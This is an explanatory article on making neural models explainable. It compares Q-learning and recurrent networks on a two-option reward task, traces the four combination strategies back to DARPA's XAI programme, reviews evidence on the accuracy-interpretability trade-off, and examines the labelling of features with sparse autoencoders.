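# Combining theory-driven and data-driven models to make neural models explainable: four strategies and their costs

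## What are theory-driven and data-driven models, and how can they be combined?

Computational neuroscience and computational psychiatry use mathematical models to describe how the brain produces behaviour and what goes differently in mental illness. Two kinds of model are common in both fields. A theory-driven model is a set of equations that states a hypothesis about how the brain or behaviour works. It has few parameters, and each one has a meaning. A data-driven model is a flexible model, such as a deep neural network, whose form comes from the data and whose purpose is to predict well. (The phrase "neural model" can refer to a model of brain activity or behaviour, or to an artificial neural network, which need not represent a brain at all.)

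*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroscience* (Fellous, Sapiro and colleagues, 2019) describes theory-driven models as highly explainable in terms of biological mechanisms and data-driven models as better at prediction. The article belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that develops methods for making the workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. Researchers would like to have the strengths of both kinds of model, and the article lists four ways of combining them.

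### One task, two models

Psychologists often study learning with a task in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and sometimes receives a reward. The person has to learn by trial and error which option gives more reward. This task is usually called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Engineers use reinforcement learning as a class of algorithms for collecting as much reward as possible, while behavioural scientists use it as a model of how animals and people decide (*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, 2025).

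The simplest model of this family is Q-learning. It assumes that the person keeps a value, Q, for each option, which is roughly the reward they expect from it. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves towards the reward r that the option has just paid, where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The value of the other option stays where it was. A second equation turns the two values into a probability of choosing A on the next trial:

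P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

With α = 0.3, β = 3 and both values starting at 0.5, P(A) is also 0.5. The person picks A and receives a reward. The reward exceeds the expectation by 0.5, so Q_A rises by 0.3 × 0.5, to 0.65. The difference between the options is now 0.15. Multiplying it by β gives 0.45, so P(A) rises to about 0.61. If the person picks A again and gets nothing, Q_A drops to 0.455, below the value of B, and P(A) falls to about 0.47.

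The learning rate α sets how far one outcome shifts an option's value, and therefore how quickly the influence of old outcomes fades. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome of an option has a weight of 0.3 in its value, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. With α close to 1, the person reacts almost only to the last outcome. The parameter β sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0, the person chooses at random whatever the values are, while at β = 10, the same difference of 0.15 gives a P(A) of about 0.82. To fit the model, a researcher searches for the α and β that make the person's actual choices most probable. The two numbers then describe how the person learns and chooses. Someone who adapts slowly when the better option changes has a low α, and someone who has learned which option is better but often picks the other one has a low β.

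Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, ran a task of this type with 34 people with unipolar depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. The participants pressed a left or a right button to earn a chocolate or a cracker, in 12 blocks of 40 seconds. In each block, the better button gave a reward with a probability of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.08, and the other with a probability of 0.05. The researchers fitted Q-learning to the choices. They also used the choices to train a recurrent network, which is a neural network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next.

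Their network had a layer of interconnected memory cells, each holding a single number. On every trial, the network received the previous action and the reward that followed. Each cell updated its number using these inputs and the previous numbers of all the cells, and an output layer converted these numbers into a probability for each button. Training adjusted the weights, or connection strengths, until the network gave a high probability to the button the person pressed next. The network's structure did not specify that the purpose of the task was to collect rewards.

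No single weight in such a network has a meaning like α's. A standard layer of this type with ten cells and two input numbers has 520 weights, and none of them represents the speed of learning. The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and retraining from a different random start can produce different weights that predict about as well.

The network predicted choices better than the other models in all three groups. Dezfouli and colleagues tested each model on people whose data they had left out of the training, and scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the button the person pressed. Lower scores are better. A model that assigns that button a probability of 0.61 scores 0.49, while a coin toss scores 0.69. The network's score was lower than that of the strongest competitor, a logistic regression on past rewards and choices, by 0.069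 among the healthy participants, 0.107 in the depression group and 0.128 in the bipolar group.

Q-learning performed poorly partly because healthy participants and participants with depression were *less* likely to choose a button again right after it had earned a reward. In the equations above, a reward raises the value of the chosen option and therefore the probability of choosing it again, and no setting of the two parameters reverses this. Q-learning mispredicted these participants' choices, but we can see which of its assumptions was wrong. The network reproduced the pattern, but its weights don't explain why it occurs.

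A modeller can repair the theory by hand. Dezfouli and colleagues built a generalised Q-learning model that keeps several values for each action, with different learning rates, and in which a higher value may make an action less likely. This model reproduced the switching after rewards, but it still predicted less well than the network. The repair also made the values harder to interpret, since a value that can put people off an option is no longer simply the reward they expect from it. It is also hard to know when to stop repairing, because the modeller usually cannot tell whether the remaining error comes from a missing mechanism or from randomness in what people do.

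More recent data-driven models are larger and more general. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a slot-machine task and the outcomes so far to language models in ordinary sentences, and compares their predictions of human choices with those of a cognitive model. The language models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Theory-driven and data-driven models differ in emphasis. Ferrante, Redish and colleagues (2018), reporting in *Computational psychiatry* on a June 2017 workshop held by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), point out that both kinds of approach involve theory and data. Theoretical ideas guide the choice of what to record, so data collection is never "atheoretical". The recurrent network, for example, received only past actions and rewards as inputs, which assumes that response times do not matter, nor whether the reward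 was a chocolate or a cracker. The researchers also took the diagnoses as given when they trained a separate network for each diagnostic group. Q-learning, in turn, has no values for α and β until somebody fits it to data. Ferrante and colleagues add that the structure a learning algorithm finds can suggest new theoretical constructs, which researchers must then test on independent data sets.

### The four strategies

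The case for combining the two approaches extends beyond psychiatry. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a thesis on causality in machine learning, Beretta (2026) argues that theory-driven models carry over well to new domains but work poorly when a system is too complex for anyone to write down its laws. Data-driven models can handle that complexity, but they may fail once the system has changed since the data were gathered. Beretta considers it an open question under what conditions combining the two keeps the strengths of each.

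Fellous and colleagues propose four ways theory-driven and data-driven models could be combined: attaching explanatory semantic information to a model's features, using simpler models, using richer models with more explanatory content, or building approximate models solely for explanation. The two-option task can illustrate all four.

A feature is any quantity that a model takes as input or computes internally, such as the number in one memory cell. A semantic label describes in human terms what a feature represents. To label the network, a researcher could use the fitted Q-learning model to compute Q_A − Q_B for every trial, then look for a cell whose number rises and falls with that difference. If there is one, "relative value of A", a term taken from the theory, is a candidate label for it. Labeling changes neither the network nor its accuracy.

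One way to simplify a model is to shrink the network to one or two cells. A researcher can then plot its entire internal state and see how it changes after a reward and after no reward. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* uses this approach in six reward-learning tasks, three with animals (monkeys, rats and mice) and three with people.

A richer model than Q-learning has more parts, each with a named function. For example, one part could track rewards and another could track the person's habit of repeating their own choices, with a small network learning the exact update rule inside each. Dezfouli and colleagues took a small step in this direction with a comparison model that adds one parameter to Q-learning for the tendency to repeat an action, or to alternate, regardless of reward.

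With an approximate model, the researcher still uses the large network for prediction, but also has it generate choices for thousands of invented reward sequences and fits Q-learning to those choices. Q-learning is then a surrogate model, a simpler model of another model, and is judged by its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network. The network of Dezfouli and colleagues tends to switch choices after a reward, as the participants did. Q-learning cannot reproduce this tendency, so the surrogate would fail to match the network there.

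None of these illustrations comes from the 2019 article. Fellous and colleagues name the four strategies in a single sentence, without citing a source or developing them. They classify actual methods differently, by whether the explanation enters through the input data, through the model or after training. Near the end they give another list, which includes integrating theory-driven and data-driven models, labelling features, discovering the governing principles of a dynamical system, and estimating how much a feature influences a prediction. That list omits simpler models and approximate models.

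### Where the list comes from

The sentence appeared earlier, almost word for word, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for research proposals that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) issued on 10 August 2016. DARPA wanted systems that users could understand and appropriately trust. One example was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to follow up. In the article, DARPA's "learning simpler models that are easier to explain" became "using simpler models", and "inferring" approximate models became "building" them.

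DARPA's call lists the four items as ways to create explainable models of any sort. Fellous and colleagues made a larger change by presenting them as ways to combine theory-driven and data-driven models, but the items do not guarantee such a combination. A short decision tree learned from patient records, for example, is simple and readable but contains no hypothesis about the brain. A strategy combines the two kinds of model only if theory enters somewhere, whether in the labels, the model's structure or the surrogate's equations.

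DARPA went on to group the approaches under three headings, which it offered as illustrations of a wider range:

- Deep explanation covers changes to deep learning that yield more explainable features or representations, or that add a facility for generating explanations. The call mentions techniques for associating concepts with the nodes of a network, and the idea of training a second network to put explanations into words, as image-captioning systems do with pictures.
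- Interpretable models are the products of alternative learning techniques with more structured or causal results. The examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are compact sets of if-then rules, and Bayesian program learning, which builds richer, more conceptual models.
- Model induction treats any existing model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can understand.

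The next day, the programme manager, Gunning, summarised each heading in one line on his slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The lines appeared on a chart of accuracy against explainability, whose axis he marked "notional". Three years later, Gunning and Aha reported in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams were developing explainable systems and that the agency had used the three strategies to categorise its portfolio of techniques.

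NIMH took up the subject in 2017 with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decoding and Modulating Behaviorally-Activated Brain Circuits*, a short concept for a funding initiative. Its presenter, Michele Ferrante, was also the first author of the workshop report and a co-author of the 2019 article. The concept lists three items: integrating data-driven and theory-driven models; labelling features with semantic information; and learning from complementary models or designing models for explanation. Integration is one of several methods in the concept, but by 2019 it had become the heading for all of them.

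NIH, the parent body of NIMH, continued to pursue this aim in a notice of 8 November 2022. It invited applications for methods that turn "black box" models into "glass box" ones without a significant loss of performance, and that explain mechanistically how experimental manipulations affect cognitive, affective or social processing. The notice's last due date was 5 February 2026.

The lists line up roughly as follows.

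| Fellous and colleagues | DARPA | NIMH, nearest item |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for features | Deep explanation | Labelling features with semantic information |
| Simpler models | Interpretable models | None |
| Richer models | Interpretable models | Integrating data-driven and theory-driven models |
| Approximate models built to explain | Model induction | Designing models for the purpose of explanation |

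The match is inexact in several places. DARPA put simpler and richer models under one heading, which makes sense because a model is simple or rich only relative to another. For example, Q-learning with a parameter for repetition is richer than plain Q-learning but far simpler than a recurrent network. Deep explanation also covers more than labelling. It includes redesigning the network before training, which is close to building a richer model, and using a second network to produce explanations, which is close to building a model solely to explain.

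The same equations can belong to different categories depending on their use. Q-learning is a theory of a person when fitted to that person's choices, but a surrogate when fitted to a network's choices. Other methods fit more than one category. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* trains a recurrent network on choices from simulated reinforcement learners, freezes the weights, and then applies the network to human data from a two-armed bandit. On each trial, the network predicts the next choice and estimates the learning model's current parameters. One could call this labelling, because some of the outputs are named theoretical quantities, or a richer model, because the theory shaped the training. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* (Wiese and Friston, 2022) describes another hybrid, generative embedding, in which a theory-driven model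 reduces each person's data to a few interpretable parameters and a machine-learning algorithm sorts people by those parameters.

### Explaining a model and explaining what it models

The move from defence to neuroscience also changed what an explanation is for. DARPA wanted to explain the AI system itself, so that an analyst, for example, could understand why the software flagged a video. Gunning and Aha list measures of success such as the user's satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental picture of the system, and performance on the task. A neuroscientist who trains a network on brain recordings or choices wants to explain the brain or the person, and an explanation of the network does that only if the network and the person work alike in the relevant respect.

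Fellous and colleagues raise this problem for decoders, models that predict a stimulus, a movement or a mental state from recorded brain activity. If a decoder simply adds up independent contributions from single cells, a researcher can trace its output back to familiar quantities such as firing rates. Even then, the brain areas that receive those signals may not use the same information as the decoder. Fellous and colleagues concede that an AI solution may be explainable in the abstract but have no biological interpretation. This matters in practice because they want such models to guide brain stimulation.

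Dezfouli and colleagues also had to check whether a pattern in their recurrent network held for people. They froze the network's weights and fed it sequences they had designed, with ten presses of the right button, then twenty of the left, and rewards at chosen points. The predicted probability of staying with a button dipped after each reward, and the dip was smaller when that button had already produced several rewards. They then found a matching pattern in the participants' records. After a reward, people in all three groups were more likely to stay with a button that had produced more than two rewards since they switched to it than with one that had not produced any before.

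Participants with depression or bipolar disorder who had just switched buttons went straight back 40 to 50 per cent of the time, but the networks for these groups showed no such tendency on the designed sequences. This was because those sequences had ten identical presses before the switch, while the participants' quick returns tended to follow short runs. When the researchers gave the networks a sequence that ended in rapid alternation, the depression and bipolar networks kept alternating, while the healthy network settled on one button. An accurate description of the networks' behaviour on the first sequences would therefore have been wrong about the patients. Even if a network matches the participants' choices, its mechanism may differ from theirs, because quite different internal processes can produce the same sequence of button presses.

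## Does a more accurate model have to be harder to explain?

A common view in explainable AI is that the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha describe a seemingly inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. They say deep learning often predicts best but is the least explainable, while decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions, are the most explainable but the least accurate. If this were always true, each of the four strategies would have to give up some accuracy to make a model explainable.

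DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability, which Gunning and Aha again describe as notional, illustrates the claim with methods such as neural nets, random forests and decision trees. It plots no measurements, its axes have no values, and it specifies no dataset, measure of accuracy or test of explainability. A measured version would need all three, and the order of the methods could change with each choice. For example, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, generally predict better than deep networks on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a named feature such as age.

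### What a restriction to simple models costs

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) set out to replace informal claims about the trade-off with a formal treatment. They leave interpretability undefined and assume that somebody has judged each model in a large class, H, to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The interpretable models form a smaller class, H_I. Learning means picking the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples, so requiring interpretability means searching H_I instead of H.

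One consequence is certain. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best training error in H_I can't be lower than the best in H. The same holds for the lowest error that any model in the class could reach on new data. But a researcher with a finite sample does not know which model that is, and the one they pick may do worse. Its error on new data has two parts:

error on new data = approximation error + estimation error

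Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, including randomness that no model could predict. Estimation error is the additional error that arises when the researcher chooses a different model because of the sample, often one that fits accidents of the sample. In the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, Q-learning could not reproduce switching after a reward. This is a source of approximation error, so recruiting more participants would not have removed it.

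Some invented numbers show how the two parts interact.

| | Simple class | Flexible class |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 |
| Large sample | 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |

With the small sample, the simple model is wrong on 12 of every 100 new cases and the flexible model on 16, even if the flexible model made fewer errors in training. With the large sample, the simple model is wrong on 10 and the flexible model on 5. Restricting the model class therefore raises accuracy by four percentage points with the small sample and lowers it by five with the large one, though only the amount of data differs.

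How much data is needed to keep estimation error small depends on how flexible the class of models is. Dziugaite and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the models in a class can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension d and a sample of m cases, the estimation error has an upper bound roughly proportional to √(d/m), so four times as much data halves the bound. When m is far larger than the VC dimension of the more flexible class, estimation error is small in both classes and only the difference in approximation error matters. With less data, the simpler class may be more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability is possible, so studies that report a trade-off do not contradict studies that report none.

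However, the bound is a poor guide to deep networks. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, an article on medical machine learning, Grote (2023) points out that these networks seem to keep improving on new data as they get deeper, even when they have effectively memorised the training sample. This has no widely accepted mathematical explanation. A researcher therefore cannot conclude from the number of weights that a network will do badly on a small dataset, and has to test it on held-out data.

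Requiring an interpretable model can also make learning computationally harder, even when a simple and accurate model exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D, or E and F". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn all rules of this form if its answer must also have this form. Learning becomes feasible if the answer may be a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the type "A or C or E". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are (2 × 20)³, or 64,000, such conditions to consider. The long list can make exactly the same predictions as the short rule but is much harder to read.

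### Why an accurate simple model may exist

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as a case where none of the accurate models is interpretable, so using an interpretable model means losing accuracy. Dezfouli and colleagues' network predicts better than Q-learning, but this does not establish a trade-off by that definition, because some other small model might predict as well as the network.

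The set of accurate models is known as the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F and a tolerance ε, the set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where L is the loss, or error, on the training data and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model misclassifies 27 per cent of cases and ε is 0.01, every model that misclassifies at most 28 per cent belongs to the set.

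Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance is how much two models differ as functions. If the Rashomon set contains the entire ball of radius δ around a complicated model, it must also contain the simple model in that ball, so the simple model is accurate too. If ten such balls fit into the set without overlapping, it contains at least ten simple models, and a larger set has room for more balls. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the assumption reasonable for decision trees, because small trees can approximate larger ones.

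Semenova and colleagues also calculate the odds for a simplified case, in which the simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are accurate, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one accurate model. If only 0.1 per cent are accurate, the sample has to be about ten times as large. They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random. Their guarantee also depends on how the models would perform on all possible data, which no one can check. In practice, they recommend running several very different algorithms on the same data as an indirect test. If all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it's worth looking for a simple model.

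In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest why large sets of near-optimal models are common. Whether a patient will fall ill within a year depends partly on events that no dataset records. This randomness makes performance on the training data a less reliable guide to performance on new patients. An analyst who sees that a model performs worse on held-out data will move to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction perform nearly as well as the best one. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) favoured shallower decision trees. In 19 datasets, they found that simpler classes had a larger fraction of near-optimal models.

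Rudin and colleagues illustrate the argument with data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, used to predict from 23 features whether a person will default on a loan. FICO released the data for a competition on explaining black-box models, and according to Rudin and colleagues the organisers did not think that an accurate interpretable model existed. Of the seven methods compared, random forests did worst, with 69.7 per cent correct. The other six ranged from 72.0 to 73.8 per cent, a spread no larger than the variation between test folds. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2 per cent, and a separate decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72. The highest score came from an interpretable model that combines several small additive models, which Rudin helped to develop. She and her co-authors are prominent advocates of interpretable models, but such different methods would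 be nearly tied even without that result.

The models agree much less about which features matter. The researchers measured how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling the feature's values and recording how much the model's loss increased.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
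| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Someone who looked only at the logistic regression would conclude that use of revolving credit is the main warning sign, but the additive model hardly relies on it. For a neuroscientist, this is a serious limitation of the Rashomon argument. A large set of similarly accurate models makes it more likely that a readable model predicts well, but less likely that this model is the only good account of the data, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it describes the actual mechanism.

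The argument has limits even where prediction is the only goal. If a complicated process determines the outcomes without noise, very few models may be nearly as accurate as the best one, and all of them may be complicated. Rudin and colleagues restrict their claim mainly to noisy tabular data. They recognise that for images and text, networks designed for the structure of the data are the clear choice. A column in a table usually has a meaning already, while a single pixel, letter, sound sample or voltage reading from a dense brain recording has very little. The model therefore has to build useful features out of thousands of inputs, and a short formula over the raw values is unlikely to do that. One exception is the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, which almost any method can recognise because the classes are far apart. Grote thinks that simple architectures may not be feasible in medicine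 and prefers to combine deep learning with interpretable components. He gives the example of a network for reading mammograms that incorporates radiologists' case-based reasoning.

Surrogates are another exception, whatever the type of data. A trained network's outputs are normally a fixed function of its inputs, with no noise. So a simpler model of the network will usually lose some fidelity, even if an equally simple model could predict the original data as well as the network does.

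### What comparisons on tabular data have found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones on the public UCI datasets. Hand concluded that researchers should often prefer the simple models. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the application.

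*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from biology and pharmacy. Random forests were more accurate than Chipper, the main transparent method, but the average difference was below 5 per cent in accuracy and below 0.1 in AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing.) The researchers judged interpretability by the type of model. Ensembles of many models counted as opaque, while decision trees and decision lists counted as transparent, so even a tree with hundreds of branches would have counted as transparent.

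Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, examined a new generation of generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider the results strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between performance and interpretability, but note that the study left out other relevant kinds of interpretable model.

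Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 16 interpretable methods, 137 regression datasets (with numerical outcomes) and 79 classification datasets. In regression, the best performers were explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods explicitly designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax", and it resembles in practice the extra computation that Dziugaite and colleagues derived in theory.

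The comparison did not include any black-box models, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy people lose by insisting on interpretability. Billa and colleagues also did not test whether people understood the models. They relied on structural proxies, such as the number of features a linear model uses or the size of a tree. They did not try to rank different types of model on a common scale, and it is hard to say whether ten coefficients are easier to understand than a tree with ten end points.

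In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested explainability with people, using public policy data. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Black-box models could be just as explainable as interpretable models to the people working with them. One possible reason is that supposedly interpretable models are less clear than people assume. Another is that extra information about a model may confuse people and make them do worse on tasks with objectively correct answers.

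These comparisons give little support to a general law that more accurate models of tabular data are harder to explain. Still, choosing an interpretable model can reduce accuracy. Johansson and colleagues found a modest loss, and additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on complicated combinations of features. Bell and colleagues' result also raises doubts about the other studies' measures of interpretability, because a model can have a simple structure and still fail to help the person who uses it.

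### How to measure the cost

Part of the disagreement is about what "explainable" means. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable. If an explanation deduces an outcome from a law, replacing that law with fifty smaller laws that together imply it leaves the deduction just as valid, but makes the explanation harder for people to understand. On this view, complete information about a network's weights and calculations could explain its output, though hardly anyone would understand the explanation. Understanding depends on the reader as well as the model, so the number of parameters can only be a rough measure of it.

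Three measures together capture most of what a combination of theory-driven and data-driven models gains or loses.

**Predictive accuracy** is how well a model predicts held-out data. The accuracy lost by using a simpler or more structured model is the difference between its accuracy and that of the best flexible model on the same data. Training error is unsuitable for this comparison because it favours the larger class of models, regardless of which model predicts better.

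A surrogate's **fidelity** to the original model can differ considerably from its predictive accuracy. Suppose that a network correctly predicts 70 of a person's 100 button presses, and that a Q-learning surrogate makes the same prediction as the network on 90 of them. The surrogate's fidelity is 90 per cent, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on how often the network was right on the ten trials where the two disagree. When a simple model makes the predictions itself and people can read it directly, it needs no surrogate, so the question of fidelity does not arise.

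One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to **predict its output**. A researcher shows participants an explanation, gives them new inputs and asks what the model will do, then compares their answers with those of participants who saw the same inputs without the explanation. Gunning and Aha list this kind of prediction among their measures of a user's mental model. Asking people whether an explanation is clear or satisfying measures something different, since they may be satisfied and still predict incorrectly.

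## Can the features of a network be given meaningful labels?

Researchers can give a memory cell in a recurrent network a label such as "relative value of A" in two ways. They can look for that quantity after training, in a network that was not designed to represent it, or they can design the network to compute quantities named in advance. Labelling a cell after training does not change the network's predictions, but the label may be wrong. Labels built in from the start are easier to check, but the design adds a constraint on how the network makes its predictions.

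### Labels for a finished network

The early methods started from a list of concepts. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels the units of networks that process images. It relies on pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the method marks the regions of the pictures where the unit is most active, and compares them with the outlines of each concept:

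overlap score = area in both the active regions and the outlines / area in at least one of them

If the active regions cover 300 pixels, the outlines of dogs cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both, the score for "dog" is 200 / 600, or 0.33. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, provided the score passes a threshold.

A concept activation vector, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, is a labelled direction in activation space, which can combine many units. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher records a layer's activations for striped pictures and for random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for striped pictures. The researcher can then shift a picture's activations slightly along the vector and see whether the network becomes more confident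 that the picture shows a zebra.

Both methods can find only the concepts that the researcher thought of testing. Automated labelling has a language model write the description instead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, describe the standard procedure for features of language models in a 2025 research update:

1. Run many texts through the network and record how active the feature is.
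2. Collect the texts that activate it most, some that activate it to lesser degrees, and some random ones that do not activate it.
3. Show these texts to a language model and ask what kind of text activates the feature.
4. Give the language model new texts without their activations, and ask it to estimate the feature's highest activation level in each.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the estimated and the true levels, which measures how well their rank orders agree.

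Suppose the description is "mentions of baseball" and five new texts have the true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the language model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, two texts are off by one place each, and the score is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. A score of 1 means the order is perfect, and 0 means the description is no help. This is the same kind of test as asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation, except that a language model makes the predictions. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it does not show what the network uses the feature for.

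Researchers usually report the average score over all features, which can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a set in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a few obscure features represent everything else. The average would be excellent, even though the features that matter most on any given text would be unintelligible. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

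### Splitting activations into sparse features

For many units, no short description would score well, because they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept. For example, a layer with two units could represent three concepts by the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit changes with all three concepts, so none of them is the right label for it. If a text usually contains only one of the concepts, three numbers, one per concept, describe the layer's activity more clearly, and two of them are usually zero.

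A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns descriptions of this type. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as two equations. If x is the list of a layer's activations, then

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first equation converts the activations into a much longer list, z, whose entries are the new features. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second equation rebuilds the activations. W_dec holds one direction for each feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus a constant. Training minimises

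‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations closely while using few features at a time. It needs no labels for this. Researchers then apply automated labelling to the features it has found, of which there may be millions.

The choice of the sparsity penalty λ affects which features appear. With a higher λ, fewer features are active and the reconstruction is worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between the two, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of features, and treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations. A label therefore describes a feature of one decomposition, and another decomposition of the same network may not contain that feature.

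Reading off the features does not change how the network runs. But some uses require the network to run on x̂ instead of x, for example when researchers build a replacement model to trace a computation through labelled features. Running the network on x̂ is also a good test of whether the features are complete, because replacing x would make no difference if the features captured everything the network uses.

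Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them makes a considerable difference in practice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage depends on where the reconstruction is inserted. In the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of the first two layers preserved most of the performance. Reconstructions of the next few layers preserved markedly less, and performance gradually recovered in the deeper ones. Reconstructions of the attention outputs, through which the model combines information from different positions in a text,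 generally did more damage than those at other sites.

He and colleagues also measured the share of the activations' variance that the features explain, which is the more common way to judge a reconstruction. Allowing more features to be active hardly changed this share, but generally preserved more of the model's performance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to distrust the measure. In many language models, a few activations are enormous and often have little to do with the content of the text. In the middle layers, they put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction almost perfectly gets a high score even if it handles the rest badly. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

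unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

When w is 0.99, the remainder is 1 per cent of the total variance, so an autoencoder that leaves 0.2 per cent of the total unexplained leaves 20 per cent of the remainder unexplained. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the remainder unexplained.

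The dominant direction also makes the features that appear most important vary between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations from different random starts, and ranked the features by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. Across five models, the average number of top-50 features with no close match in another run ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features picked at random. Many different sets of features can add up to the dominant direction, and each run produces a different set. The features in a set also point partly in other directions, where they cancel each other out. Removing one feature upsets this cancellation and worsens the predictions, so the feature looks important. Labels for the top-ranked features would therefore mostly describe accidents of a particular training run.

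The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the 50 most important features then recurred, but only 44 to 68 per cent of all features did, so about a third to over half of the labels still depend on the random start.

Good labelling scores also do not guarantee that the features reflect something the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares autoencoders for trained language models with autoencoders for models with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar labelling scores and reconstruction quality. This may be because a model with random weights still preserves information about which words a text contains, and a feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe. To show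 that a label reveals something about a trained network, a researcher needs a comparison with a random network as well as a high score.

### Tests against simpler methods

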